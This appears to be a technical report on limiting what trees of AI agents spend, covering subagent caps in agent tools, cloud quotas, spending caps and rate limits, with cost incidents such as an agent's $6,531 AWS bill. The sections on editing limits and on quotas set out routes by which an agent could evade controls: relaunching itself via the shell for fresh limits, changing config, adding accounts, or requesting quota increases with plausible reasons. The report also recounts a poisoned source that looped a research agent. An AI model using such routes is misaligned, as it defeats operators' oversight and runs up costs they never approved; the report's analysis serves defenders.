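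A separate test by Ye and Tan gives some idea of how tight limits affect agents' work. They ran 70 programming problems with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, and again with no token limit and up to six rounds. The limited agents used 90% fewer tokens and solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for the other agents, a difference too small to be statistically significant at this sample size. The limited agents used only 3,461 tokens on average, far below their budget, so the lower cap on rounds, or the prompts that told them how much was left, may explain more of the reduction than the token limit does.

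Talluri and colleagues' proof assumes that each action uses a fixed amount of the budget. They acknowledge that when the amounts vary, their guarantee holds only on average and doesn't cap any single run, so they add a formula for the probability of a large overrun. If a run has a budget of 100,000 tokens and takes 50 steps of up to 6,000 tokens each, as they assume, the probability of using twice the budget is at most about 1 in 67,000. For the coder in their example, which has 10,000 tokens and five steps, the formula shows only that this probability is at most 33%. Their experiments hardly tested budgets under pressure, since they used a stand-in for a standard coding benchmark and only five multi-step tasks.

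To enforce the limit strictly, software can refuse any call that could use more than the remaining budget. *Concordat* does part of this by capping the length of each answer at the number of tokens left, but the text the model reads also uses tokens.

A firm limit leaves more of a budget unused, especially when the allotments are small. Suppose an agent has 10,000 tokens, and each call reads 1,000 and may write up to 7,000. The first call uses 3,000, which leaves 7,000. The software must refuse a second call because it could use 8,000, though it would probably use about 3,000. If ten subagents with separate allotments all stop at this point, 70,000 of their 100,000 tokens go unused. If they instead share one balance of 100,000 and make their calls one at a time, the software refuses a call only when fewer than 8,000 tokens remain.

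## What do the limits built into agent software bound?

Few people who run agents write their own software to divide budgets. They rely on a product's built-in settings, most of which limit the number of agents but not how much money they spend.

The table gives the default limits of five products in autumn 2026. Docker's agent tool runs agents that a user defines in a configuration file. Google's workflow builder, part of its Gemini Enterprise AI product for businesses, lets staff assemble agents on a canvas. "None listed" means the product's documentation of these limits includes no such setting.

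| Product | Generations below the root | Subagents running at once | Total ever started | Limit in money or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 in a session, with exceptions | No limit | Subscription usage limits; optional monthly budgets for organisations |
| OpenAI Codex | 1 in older documentation, none listed in newer | 6 in older documentation, chosen by Codex in newer | None listed | Optional token budget |
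| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 for each parent | No limit on ordinary subagents | None listed |
| Docker's agent | None listed | None listed | None listed | Optional budget for a session |
| Google's workflow builder | 1 | 1 | At most 100 steps in a flow | None listed |

Google Cloud allows the smallest tree of agents. A subagent can't call another subagent, and a chat agent can choose among at most 50. These fixed limits make the work slow, since 50 subagents that need five minutes each take more than four hours to run one after another, while Claude Code could run them 20 at a time in 15 minutes. Google also has a daily quota for creating agents, but it counts new agent designs rather than runs and doesn't apply to pay-as-you-go customers.

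### Claude Code

Anthropic changed Claude Code's limits repeatedly during 2026:

- In the second week of June, Anthropic (2026) let subagents start subagents of their own, up to five levels deep.
- On 18 June it extended that limit to *foreground* subagents, which make the main conversation wait until they finish. Until then these had no depth limit, according to Matins (2026), a daily brief on software changes.
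- On 19 July it instructed Claude not to start subagents unless the user asks, as Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026) records.
- On 21 July it introduced the cap of 20 running subagents. The same release turned nesting off by default, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026).
- It later turned nesting back on, with the present limit of three layers.

For about six weeks, Claude Code let subagents launch their own subagents but did not cap how many could run, so its trees of subagents had no maximum size.

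The cap of 20 covers all generations of subagents in a session, so nesting doesn't raise it. When 20 subagents are running, the tool for starting another returns an error with an instruction not to retry. Claude then does the work itself or asks the user to raise the cap, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026).

The cap has exceptions, however. Anthropic doesn't enforce it in sessions that use *ultracode*, one of the product's effort settings. A finished subagent that Claude resumes counts toward the cap but isn't checked against it, so if 20 are running and Claude resumes another 10, the session has 30. Agents in a *workflow*, a script that Claude writes to direct many subagents, have separate limits. Anthropic (2026) introduced workflows in May to run dozens to hundreds of subagents.

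Claude Code enforces the depth limit by not giving subagents at the third layer the tool for starting agents. A user can also limit how many turns a subagent takes, but this limit is weaker because Claude can resume a subagent that has reached it.

In the Agent SDK, Anthropic's library for building the same agent into other programs, nested subagents run in the background when one setting is switched off. They may then keep running after the agent that started them has stopped.

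### Codex

OpenAI's older documentation for Codex listed default limits of six open agent threads and one generation of subagents. It warned that if more generations were allowed, a broad instruction to delegate could lead agents to launch more subagents repeatedly, and that the thread limit would not remove the cost of this.

Even at a depth of 1, six threads can do a lot of work. The same documentation described an experimental tool that starts one worker for each row of a data file, with a default limit of 30 minutes per worker. Running six workers at a time, a file of 10,000 rows could take 833 hours, or nearly 35 days.

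OpenAI's newer page lists no depth setting. It renames the thread cap and lets Codex choose the default, so users know the cap only if they set it themselves.

OpenAI has also let Codex delegate in more circumstances. In June, *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) described a new mode that lets Codex start subagents without being asked, though the caps on threads and depth still apply. In the ordinary mode at that time, only the user's own prompt could trigger delegation, not instructions stored with the code. According to the newer documentation, project instructions can trigger it too. A file that comes with somebody else's code could therefore cause Codex to start subagents, even if the user has not read the file.

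### The largest tree OpenClaw permits

OpenClaw's default limits have become much looser. CoderClaw's documentation, which appears to copy an early version of OpenClaw's, gives a depth limit of 1 and a cap of eight running subagents for the whole program. A later version of OpenClaw's page raised the depth limit to 5 but still described the cap of eight as program-wide. OpenClaw now applies the cap separately to each session that starts subagents.

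According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, the caps apply to each session separately, not to the total on the Gateway, the server program that runs the agents. OpenClaw does this so that one busy session doesn't use up another's places.

Whether the cap is global determines how many of the 3,905 subagents permitted by the defaults can work at once. Under a global cap, eight work at a time and the rest wait. If each subagent needs five minutes, and parents give up their slots while waiting for their children, the whole tree takes about 41 hours, which would give somebody time to notice.

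Under the current rule, each parent may have eight children running but only five active, so it never reaches the limit of eight. All 3,905 subagents can therefore work at once if the computer can support them. At an assumed $2 an hour per agent, they would cost $7,810 an hour, compared with $16 under a global cap of eight agents.

An operator can raise the number of active children to 20 per parent. The limit of eight then takes effect, but each of the eight can have eight running children of its own, and so on through five generations:

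8 + 64 + 512 + 4,096 + 32,768 = 37,448.

OpenClaw does limit the total number of agents in a separate mode called Swarm. By default, a Swarm group may have 32 agents running at once and 200 in total. But if one of those agents starts ordinary subagents, they count against that agent's own limits, not the group's. Subagents that run inside Codex follow Codex's limits, and OpenClaw doesn't count them in its queues.

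A time limit on each agent doesn't stop the tree either, because the children a parent has already started keep running after the parent reaches its limit. A user can cancel all the descendants by typing a stop command in the main chat, but commands that those agents deliberately started in the background keep running, and so would any instances the agents had rented.

### Limits in money and tokens

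A spending limit would cap any of these trees, whatever its shape, but users generally have to switch one on. Docker's agent has no budget by default. A user can set one for all the agents to share, in money, tokens or working time. Docker adds up their working time, so ten agents working in parallel for one minute use ten minutes.

Docker's named budgets cover only the agents whose definitions list them. An agent that lists none has no budget limit unless the user has also set a budget for the whole run. Docker checks its limits between turns, so a run can exceed them by whatever the turn in progress uses.

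Codex has an optional token budget that covers several threads. The sample configuration in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) sets a limit of one million tokens and counts each token the model reads as a tenth of a token. A run could therefore read up to ten million tokens before reaching the limit. Vaughan treats the limit as soft and suggests setting it above the expected use by one full answer per thread. With six threads and answers of up to 10,000 tokens, the margin is 60,000 tokens.

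Besides the usage limits that Claude Code's subagents share, organisations can set spending limits if their staff connect through the *Claude apps gateway*, a server that passes requests to the model. At the end of October, Anthropic (2026) added a monthly budget that the members of a group share, on top of each member's own limit. If 20 developers may each spend $500 but their group has a budget of $5,000, they can't spend $10,000 together. Unlike a budget for one session, the group budget covers every session that members start through the gateway.

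But a developer may belong to several groups, and an administrator then sets which group's budget is charged first. A charge to one group's budget does not necessarily reduce the others, so a single group's budget may not limit all the spending by a member's agents.

### Editing a limit or starting outside it

Many of these settings are in files on the machine where the agent works. Claude Code's file tools prompt the user before editing its settings files. Since 30 October 2026, they have also prompted the user before editing the local copy of settings that an organisation manages centrally. Shell commands go through separate permission checks.

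When Docker ends a run, it displays a message that names the setting to raise. This helps the user, but it would also help an agent that later read the message and could write to the file containing that setting.

OpenClaw applies changes in the depth limit to running sessions. If an operator has turned nesting off, an agent with permission to edit the configuration could turn it back on and delegate immediately. It still couldn't set a depth above 5 or allow more than 20 active children per parent, because those are the highest values the program accepts.

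An agent with a command line may be able to get around these limits without editing anything. Subagents at Claude Code's depth limit can still use the shell, and a shell command can start Claude Code again. According to Anthropic's changelog for 3 November 2026, a copy of Claude Code started inside a session on servers that organisations run themselves now gets its own session ID by default. The limits of 20 subagents and three layers apply to each session, so the new session would presumably start with the full limits available.

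An agent could get around Docker's budget the same way. One example in Docker's documentation is an unattended agent with a shell and a 15-minute limit. If that agent used the shell to start a second run, the new session would have its own 15 minutes.

Limits above the session still apply. The second copy of Claude Code uses the same subscription, so its requests count toward the same usage limits. On Linux, its processes also stay in the same control group, where an operator can limit their number. Anthropic describes a *routine* as a session that runs on a schedule in the cloud. A routine would be outside that control group, so an agent that could create routines could start work that the group's process limit doesn't cover.

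### Overruns on record

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes the largest set of documented overruns, with 63 confirmed incidents in 21 open-source agent projects between 2023 and 2026. Khan began with projects that had at least 1,000 stars on GitHub and either offered a setting for cost or tokens or had an issue report with excessive cost in its title. Khan then searched the issue reports for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. These were the 63 incidents, 28 cases where a project's maintainers acknowledged a missing control, 14 feature requests and five borderline cases.

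Khan's counts of failure types cover all 110 entries, not just the incidents:

- 27 concern *retry loops*, in which an agent repeats a failing step.
- 22 concern costs that users could not see properly.
- 13 concern text that grows as the agent works and makes later calls more expensive.
- 12 concern software with no budget feature at all.
- 11 concern fan-out through delegation.

The rest concern storage, images and other media, and settings the software silently dropped. A second rater agreed closely with Khan on whether each entry was an incident, a gap or a request (Cohen's kappa was 0.837, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). They agreed less on the failure types (kappa was 0.44), so the counts in the list are rough.

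The catalogue shows that overruns recur in independently written software, but it can't show how common they are. Khan chose projects and reports partly because they mentioned the problem, and nobody knows how many runs finished without trouble. Khan later examined 20 popular projects without that filter and found at least one relevant report in 12 of them. This result doesn't measure the share of runs that had overruns, and only one person classified the reports.

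The most expensive incident in the catalogue cost one user about $2,150. Reports of much larger sums have less support. Ye and Tan mention a $47,000 bill, and *Claude Code v2.1.172*, a reposted article, gives the same figure without a source. In the article's version, a financial services team ran 23 subagents and received the invoice three days later. Because the same sum appears in two different stories, it's hard to treat either as evidence of what a runaway costs.

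OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, raised *unbounded consumption* from tenth to sixth place in its 2026 list for applications built on language models, SC Media reported. The category covers applications that don't properly control their use of resources.

The security company Forcepoint demonstrated one such attack. A research agent consulted a source that an attacker had filled with endless "related topics", which the agent had instructions to follow up. Without a limit on calls or depth, it made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. A second agent had a call budget, a depth limit and a *circuit breaker*, a check that ends the run when tasks multiply too fast. It made one call, which cost $0.02.

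Forcepoint chose those numbers itself. It stopped the first agent at 500 calls, assumed a price of two cents per call and simulated the source. It has not yet seen this attack in practice. The demonstration shows, as expected, that a limit can interrupt the loop, but the ratio of 500 to 1 doesn't measure real savings. An agent that stops after one call has probably done little research.

The limits in Forcepoint's demonstration apply to the number of calls, which can be a poor measure of spending. In an example from OWASP, an agent rereads its growing history at every turn, so the cost per turn rises from about $0.001 to $0.50 by the hundredth turn. If the rise is steady, 100 turns cost about $25, and stopping after 50 would save roughly three quarters of that.

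### The cost of tight limits

All these limits can also stop useful work, and how much they stop depends partly on what happens when an agent reaches one. A Claude Code subagent that can't delegate does the work itself, and OpenClaw puts extra runs in a queue, so the task may take longer but can still finish. Docker ends the run and leaves any remaining work undone. Anthropic turned nesting off by default in July and later restored three layers, which suggests that it found a complete ban too strict, though it may have had other reasons.

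There is little evidence on how much quality suffers, and Ye and Tan's programming test was too small to settle it.

A budget limit that reserves money before each call can stop an agent that still has enough to continue. Khan wrote a budget library that sets aside the estimated cost of each call, refuses any call that the remaining budget can't cover, and afterward returns what the call didn't use. In Khan's measurements, the basic version set aside four to six times the actual cost. Suppose an agent has $0.90 left and its calls really cost $0.20 each. If the library sets aside five times that amount, it refuses the next call, although the agent could have paid for four more.

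A more exact estimate avoids most of this waste, but it adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. An agent that makes 1,000 calls in a row would wait an extra 15 to 30 minutes.

In 160 test runs on live models, Khan's library never exceeded its cap and never refused a call that it should have allowed. In another test, the cap was smaller than the amount the library had to set aside, and it avoided overspending in all 30 runs by refusing every call. Khan also found that a simple Python counter kept a single agent within budget equally well. With several subagents, the library did better than a carelessly written counter, which let simultaneous calls overspend the shared budget in all 30 runs.

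These results don't extend to models whose providers charge for hidden reasoning. The usual cap on answer length doesn't limit that reasoning, so the library can't calculate a call's maximum cost. For such models, Khan recommends using the provider's reasoning controls as the main limit and the library as a backup.

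## Do cloud quotas cap how many machines an organisation's agents can launch?

The limits in agent software apply to subagents, tokens or working time, not to the machines that an agent rents. The cloud provider records each of those machines and refuses to start another if it would put the account over its quota.

Besides catching mistakes, quotas keep one customer from taking machines that others need, since each region's data centres hold a limited number. A separate count for each account and region is enough for both purposes, because a customer's machines in Sydney don't use up capacity in Frankfurt. Capping an organisation's total would require a count across all its accounts and regions.

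### What AWS counts

AWS customers rent instances through EC2, which measures quotas in *vCPUs*, or virtual processor cores. A quota of 48 vCPUs allows one very large instance or 48 of the smallest.

The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists the default quotas for instances rented by the second. An account may run 5 vCPUs of standard instances in each region and none of any other type. The excluded types include those with graphics processors or Amazon's own AI chips, so an account with these defaults can't rent the usual hardware for running a large model until AWS raises its quota.

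Suppose the company with the database task has these defaults, and its root agent tries to launch three instances with 2 vCPUs each. The first two start. The third would bring the total to 6 vCPUs, and a launch that would exceed the quota fails, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*. The subagents could still launch one instance with a single vCPU, which would use up the region's quota and limit the tree to three machines instead of 16,383.

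The default used to be higher. *Vcpu limit in ec2 instances*, a question on AWS's support forum, quotes an older list that allowed 1,152 vCPUs of standard instances, though new accounts could start with less. With that quota, the company's agents could run 576 of the 2-vCPU instances in one region.

A low quota can also serve as an alarm, because AWS can warn a customer whose usage reaches 80% or 90% of it. But the quota counts only running instances of this kind, not stopped ones, whose disks still cost money. AWS has separate quotas for spot instances, which are spare machines it rents at a discount and can take back, and for Lambda, its service for running short pieces of code without renting a machine. An agent that reaches one quota can try another.

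### Accounts multiplied by regions

If an organisation has A accounts that can each use R regions, with a quota of q vCPUs per region, its agents can run up to A × R × q vCPUs at once.

AWS lists 34 regions, not counting two for the US government, and an organisation may have 10 accounts by default. If the default of 5 vCPUs applies everywhere, the ceiling is

10 × 34 × 5 = 1,700 vCPUs.

At an assumed 4 cents per vCPU per hour, running 5 vCPUs for a 30-day month costs $144, and running 1,700 costs $48,960. Half of those regions are switched off in a new account, which would halve the larger cost, but an administrator can switch them on.

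The 10-account limit is also a quota. Some new organisations start with fewer, and AWS may grant up to 50,000, depending on the customer's qualifications and needs. With 50,000 accounts, the same defaults would allow 8.5 million vCPUs.

Only the *management account*, which heads the organisation and pays for the other accounts, can request this increase. Customers used to rely on AWS staff to find out their limit on accounts. Since August 2026, anyone logged in to the management account with permission to view quotas can see the limit and how much of it is in use (AWS, 2026).

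An agent with administrator rights in the management account could also create new accounts. AWS accepts about one creation request every ten seconds and works on up to five at a time, so an agent might fill the ten places within minutes. It could free a place by removing an account from the organisation, which AWS allows once the account is four days old. The account would continue to exist outside the organisation. Closing an account wouldn't free its place until AWS closed it permanently, some time later.

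AWS therefore counts the accounts in an organisation but doesn't add up the machines in them. An organisation can sort its accounts into groups, nested up to five levels deep, and apply permission rules to each group, but it can't set a vCPU quota that a group's accounts share.

Planning for failures tends to increase an organisation's total quota. AWS advises customers to set quotas in standby regions high enough for those regions to take over from the main one, and notes that raising a quota doesn't reserve capacity or cost anything. A company that runs 500 vCPUs in Ohio, with Oregon as a standby, would want a quota of at least 500 in both. Until Ohio fails, a runaway agent can use the whole quota in Oregon, where the company may not be watching closely.

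### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud groups resources into *projects*, and an organisation can sort its projects into folders. The ordinary processor quotas apply to one project, usually in one region. Google also limits a project's processors across all regions, so using more regions doesn't raise the project's total beyond that limit. The organisation's total can still grow with the number of projects. If a folder contains 20 projects and each may run 100 vCPUs, together they may run 2,000. Google limits how many projects a customer can create, but it raises that limit on request. A few of its quotas cover a whole folder or organisation, but the ordinary processor quotas don't.

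Microsoft's cloud, Azure, uses *subscriptions* in place of accounts. Each launch must fit within two quotas, one for all the vCPUs the subscription runs in that region and another for the type of machine.

In 2025 Microsoft added *quota groups*, which let an organisation pool quota from several subscriptions and redistribute it among them. If a group has 300 vCPUs and an administrator allots 100 to one subscription, 200 remain for the others. This applies the conservation rule to machines, keeping the group's total constant until Microsoft grants more. Azure still checks each launch against the subscription's own quota. A quota group doesn't cap the whole organisation, because an administrator has to add each subscription to a group, and a subscription outside the group has its own quota.

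| Provider | Ordinary quota on processors | Adds up regions? | Adds up the organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | One account in one region | No | No, but it limits the number of accounts |
| Google Cloud | One project, usually in one region | Yes, through an additional quota | No, but it limits the number of projects |
| Azure | One subscription in one region | No | No, but a quota group can divide a fixed amount among its members |

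### Two systems designed to count the whole tree

OpenStack is open-source software that universities and companies use to run their own clouds. It also has projects, which can contain other projects. A university might give its physics department 1,000 vCPUs and let the department create projects for its research groups. If every project has a separate quota, the department can exceed 1,000 vCPUs by creating more projects.

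In 2018 OpenStack's developers introduced a *strict two-level* model to prevent this. The combined usage of the department and the projects directly below it cannot exceed the department's limit. The projects' limits can still add up to more than 1,000, as with process limits in Linux control groups.

The model doesn't allow a third level, largely to keep the check fast and easy to understand. Before each launch, the software has to add up the usage of every project in the tree, which takes longer as the tree grows. Refusals are also harder to explain in a deep tree. A group that has used 10 of its 50 vCPUs might fail to start a machine because projects it can't see have used up a limit set three levels above it.

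OpenStack is still maintained, but its two-level model was never finished. Its identity service stores the limits and checks that they are consistent. Other services, such as the one that starts machines, are supposed to enforce them through a shared library. But in 2024, the library's code for the two-level model was still a placeholder that only returned an error.

Kubernetes, a system for running containers on a cluster of machines, ordinarily applies each quota to one *namespace*, a named section of the cluster. An add-on called the Hierarchical Namespace Controller let teams create namespaces below their own without asking the cluster's administrator, so a team could have multiplied its quota by creating more of them. The add-on's *hierarchical resource quotas* prevented this by limiting the total used by a namespace and all its descendants. If a team with a limit of 100 vCPUs created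 ten namespaces, and ten more under each of those, all of them shared the 100. The Kubernetes project archived the add-on in 2025, so the code is still available but no longer receives official fixes.

Counting a whole tree is easier in Kubernetes because each cluster keeps a central record of what it runs. AWS keeps its regions largely independent so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. To enforce a total for an organisation, AWS would have to check a shared counter before each launch in any region, and launches might fail everywhere if that counter failed. Azure's quota groups avoid this check by allotting the quota in advance.

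### How quotas rise, and who can raise them

An agent with ordinary administrator rights in an AWS account can ask for a higher EC2 quota, but it must submit a separate request for each region, and AWS reviews every request. If AWS asks for a reason, the agent can give a plausible one, and the reviewer may not be able to tell that no person wants the machines.

AWS also lets an organisation create a template that requests quota increases for each new account. According to AWS's *Service Quota Observability Across Regions and Accounts*, a template can contain up to ten requests. If each of the ten asks for 256 vCPUs in a different region and AWS approves them all, a new account can run 2,560 vCPUs in those regions instead of 50. The organisation sets the template in its management account, so an agent with administrator rights only in another account can't change it. But the agent could use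 the higher quotas if somebody gave it a new account to work in.

AWS also raises EC2 quotas automatically, based on an account's usage, so an agent without permission to request an increase may still get one by running more machines. In KeyKOS, by contrast, a program could use a meter without being able to refill it. A runaway that lasts a day may not gain any quota this way, but a tree of agents that grows over several months could end up with a much higher quota without anyone at the company deciding to raise it.

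If a customer switches on Google's optional *quota adjuster*, it monitors a project's usage and requests an increase when usage comes close to the quota. Google also lets customers set a quota below the amount it has approved, which AWS's request process isn't designed for. This lower quota could be a useful limit on agents, but an agent with Google's broad Owner or Editor role could remove it, because both roles include permission to change quotas.

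An AWS organisation can use a *service control policy*, a rule that limits what everyone in an account can do, including administrators, to stop its agents from requesting higher quotas. The policy should also block support tickets, since customers can request increases through them. Another policy can restrict an account to one region. These policies don't apply to the management account, so an agent with administrator rights there could still request higher quotas and change the policies.

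Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells agent controls, points out that AWS checks quotas and these policies when a request arrives, so both can block a launch immediately. Neither depends on what a run has already spent, so an agent may keep its permitted machines running for months.

Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, recommends a policy that blocks expensive types of machine. In InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), he argues that an agent which can launch only small instances "caps its own damage". But such a policy checks the type of each machine, not how many are already running. With a quota of 240 vCPUs, an agent that can't start five 48-vCPU instances can still start 240 instances with 1 vCPU each, at about the same total price. Blocking the large types therefore doesn't lower the total that the quota allows, though the agent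 has to launch more machines to reach it, which may give somebody time to notice.

InfoQ also recommends a separate account for each agent workload, so that strict policies don't interfere with other work. The extra account raises the organisation's total ceiling, but it can lower the ceiling for one tree of agents. Suppose the root agent's login reaches only that account, one policy allows only one region, and another denies requests for quota increases. A and R are then both 1, and every standard instance that the root or its descendants rent with that login counts toward the same quota. By default, that quota is 5 vCPUs, however many agents share it. The organisation still has to watch for automatic quota increases and set separate limits for spot instances and other services.

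### The network scan of May 2026

In May 2026 an agent ran up an AWS bill of $6,531.30 in about a day while trying to scan DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise the techniques that run the internet's backbone. The main record is *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* by Lan Tian (2026), a network engineer who watched the episode. The operator's account comes from messages that Lan Tian reported. Kelly found that the originals were either behind a login or missing from the public archive, so outsiders can't check them.

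On 9 May the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could index the network. It mentioned a deadline the following week, when its AWS key would expire. According to InfoQ, the agent decided that the scan needed 20 gigabits per second with spare capacity. It chose five m8g.12xlarge instances, along with Lambda functions and load balancers, which spread traffic over several machines. People discussing the case later estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

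The agent described all these resources in a template for CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds everything listed in a file. It then deployed the template repeatedly, and each deployment created another set of resources. The operator stopped the agent after noticing several charges on a credit card. The operator later blamed the repeated deployments and said that AWS had reduced the charge to $1,894.

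None of these accounts includes an itemised bill, so it isn't clear how much of the money went on instances. At an assumed $2 an hour each, five instances cost $240 a day, so rent alone would reach $6,531 in 24 hours only if about 27 such sets were running. Charges for data sent out of AWS may have contributed, since Lan Tian's post has a section headed "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic". At an assumed 9 cents per gigabyte, sending 20 gigabits per second would cost $810 an hour and reach the full bill in about eight hours, though there is no evidence that the agent ever sent data that fast. A vCPU quota doesn't limit data transfer charges.

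It is also unclear whether a quota stopped any of the deployments. AWS's *Amazon EC2 M8g Instances* lists the m8g.12xlarge with 48 vCPUs, so a quota of 5 vCPUs would have blocked even the first. If the agent ran these machines, the AWS account must have had a quota of at least 48 vCPUs, or 240 if all five ran at once in one region. The operator may have had an older account, or AWS may have raised the quota earlier. None of the reports mentions the agent requesting an increase.

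If the account had the older default of 1,152 vCPUs, 24 of these instances could have run at once in one region. They would have cost $48 an hour, or $1,152 a day, less than a fifth of the bill. The rest would have come from other regions or from charges that this quota doesn't cover.

The operator announced a plan to restart the agent with a more restricted AWS key and a limit of 100 megabits per second on scanning. At the same assumed price, traffic at that speed would cost about $4 an hour. The key would matter more, because the agent could not have deployed the template without permission to create instances, load balancers or Lambda functions. Kelly found no evidence that the operator put either measure in place.

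## Do spending caps and rate limits act in time?

Unlike a processor quota, a spending cap can cover anything that has a price, including machine rental, data transfer and model calls. But it can act too late, because a provider has to learn what an agent has spent before it can refuse the next request.

Besides budget alerts and spending caps, some providers offer a *prepaid balance*, which is money the customer pays before using the service. The service stops when the balance runs out.

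Spending alerts are easy to confuse with caps, but only caps stop spending. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, an organisation can set a monthly limit on its use of OpenAI's API (the interface through which programs call its models), but requests still go through after it passes that limit unless someone also turns on "Enforce a hard limit".

OpenAI has changed before whether its project spending limits block requests. In May 2024 Willison, in *OpenAI*, welcomed a new monthly cap on each project, above which OpenAI would reject requests. Later, in the forum thread *Project limits not being respected*, a customer described setting a $1 budget, receiving a warning email at that amount and still being able to make calls. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that project limits no longer blocked requests. OpenAI brought hard limits back in 2026. Until then, a customer who had tested the cap in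 2024 and continued to rely on it would have had only an alert.

An alert also helps only if somebody reads it and acts quickly, and small charges may not trigger one. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) describes a group that collected API keys, which identify paying customers, from public code and tested them with requests too small to set off the owners' alerts.

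### Why billing lags behind use

A large provider doesn't have an exact running total of each customer's spending. Roughly, a charge goes through these steps:

1. A server handles a request and records what it used, such as 12,000 tokens.
2. The server sends this record to a billing system, which receives records from many other servers too.
3. The billing system looks up the price, applies any discounts and adds the charge to the customer's total.
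4. If the total is above the cap, the system tells the servers to refuse new requests, and this message takes time to reach them all.

According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, actual costs usually take up to a day to appear, and sometimes longer. The forum post *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* describes a $14,000 bill for a family tyre shop in Brazil. The charges reportedly took ten hours to appear.

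So that caps act sooner, Google estimates the cost of some services from their list prices, without discounts. Caps on AI services then take effect within minutes, according to *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026). This makes the cap stricter for customers with discounts. For example, a customer who pays 30% below the list price would reach a $1,000 cap with a real bill of $700.

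The overshoot, or what an agent spends beyond the cap, has a simple bound. Let D be the delay between the moment spending reaches the cap and the moment the provider refuses all new requests. If charges grow by at most s per hour during the delay, and the work still under way at the end of it costs another W, then

overshoot ≤ s × D + W.

The size of the cap doesn't appear in this formula, so lowering the cap reduces the total bill but not the overshoot.

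For model calls, W is usually small, because each agent has only a few answers in progress. If 1,000 agents are each waiting for an answer that costs 50 cents, W is $500. But a rented machine keeps running until somebody switches it off. If a cap blocks new machines and leaves 100 running at $2 an hour, W grows by $4,800 a day.

### Ten minutes at the speed of a real runaway

Google introduced spending caps for individual projects on its Gemini API in March 2026. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) puts the delay in enforcing them at about ten minutes and notes that customers pay for whatever they spend in that time. Several reported cases suggest how large that amount could be.

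One case, which involved no attack, comes from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds that a tool had failed on a corrupted value and the agent kept trying to correct it.

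Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that a thief ran up $82,314.44 in 48 hours at a firm that normally spent $180 a month on Gemini. According to Techzine, the firm consists of three developers in Mexico, and the theft took place on 11 and 12 February. Although the case involved a thief and not a runaway agent, it shows how much can be spent through a single key before its owner reacts.

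The fastest spending in this report involves Jet Night, a service that resells access to models, apparently with stolen keys. Help Net Security reports that one of Jet Night's suppliers made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs.

| Case | Average spending per hour | Overshoot with a ten-minute delay | Overshoot with a ten-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
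| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | About $8,333 | Nearly the whole bill |
| Stolen Gemini key | $1,715 | $286 | $17,149 |
| Supplier of Jet Night | About $125,000 | About $20,833 | Nearly the whole bill |

These figures assume steady spending and leave out W. The accounting agent finished in less than an hour and the supplier in less than eight hours, so their true average spending rates were somewhat higher. Any of the three may also have spent much faster at times.

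With a $500 cap, the accounting agent would have reached the limit after 36 seconds and spent another $8,333 in the ten minutes before the cap took effect, for a total of $8,833. Lowering the cap to $100 would have saved only $400, while cutting the delay to one minute would have saved $7,500.

The same delay would have mattered much less to the firm in Mexico, which would have owed about $486 with a $200 cap. The firm had no such cap available in February, and it complained that Google didn't offer spending caps for each API.

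A developer in the forum post *Feature Request* called the ten-minute delay an unacceptable financial risk, because an accidental loop could cost thousands of dollars before the cap acted. That is correct at the accounting agent's rate of spending but too pessimistic at the rate of the Gemini theft, so the risk depends mainly on how fast an agent can spend.

### How a rate limit makes the overshoot finite

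Rate limits restrict that speed. Many systems, including Anthropic's according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, use a method called a *token bucket*. Its tokens have nothing to do with pieces of text, so it is easier to think of them as tickets:

1. The bucket holds at most b tickets.
2. New tickets arrive at a steady rate r, and any that don't fit are lost.
3. Each request takes one ticket, and the provider refuses a request that finds the bucket empty.

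In a period t, an agent can use at most the b tickets already in the bucket and the r × t tickets that arrive, so

requests in time t ≤ b + r × t.

A limit that stores up to 60 tickets and adds 60 a minute would let an agent make up to 120 requests in the first minute and 660 in the first ten. The accounting agent's calls cost about $3.33 each, so during a ten-minute delay this limit would have held the overshoot to about $2,200, compared with $8,333 at the agent's actual speed.

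The calculation requires a maximum price per request. If one call can cost 10 cents and another $10, a limit on the number of requests only loosely limits spending. Anthropic therefore also limits the text tokens that a model may read and write each minute. At the lowest of its standard levels, an organisation can send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests a minute, and the model can read up to 2 million tokens and write up to 400,000 in that time. At assumed prices of $5 and $25 per million tokens, the organisation could spend up to $20 a minute, or $200 during a ten-minute delay.

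But for most models, Anthropic's token limits don't count tokens that the model rereads from a *cache*, a temporary store of text it has already processed. Customers still pay for these tokens, at a reduced price. If each of the 4,000 requests rereads 100,000 cached tokens at an assumed 50 cents per million, the cached text adds $200 a minute, ten times what the token limits seem to allow. Most models also have separate limits, so an agent that uses several models can spend even faster.

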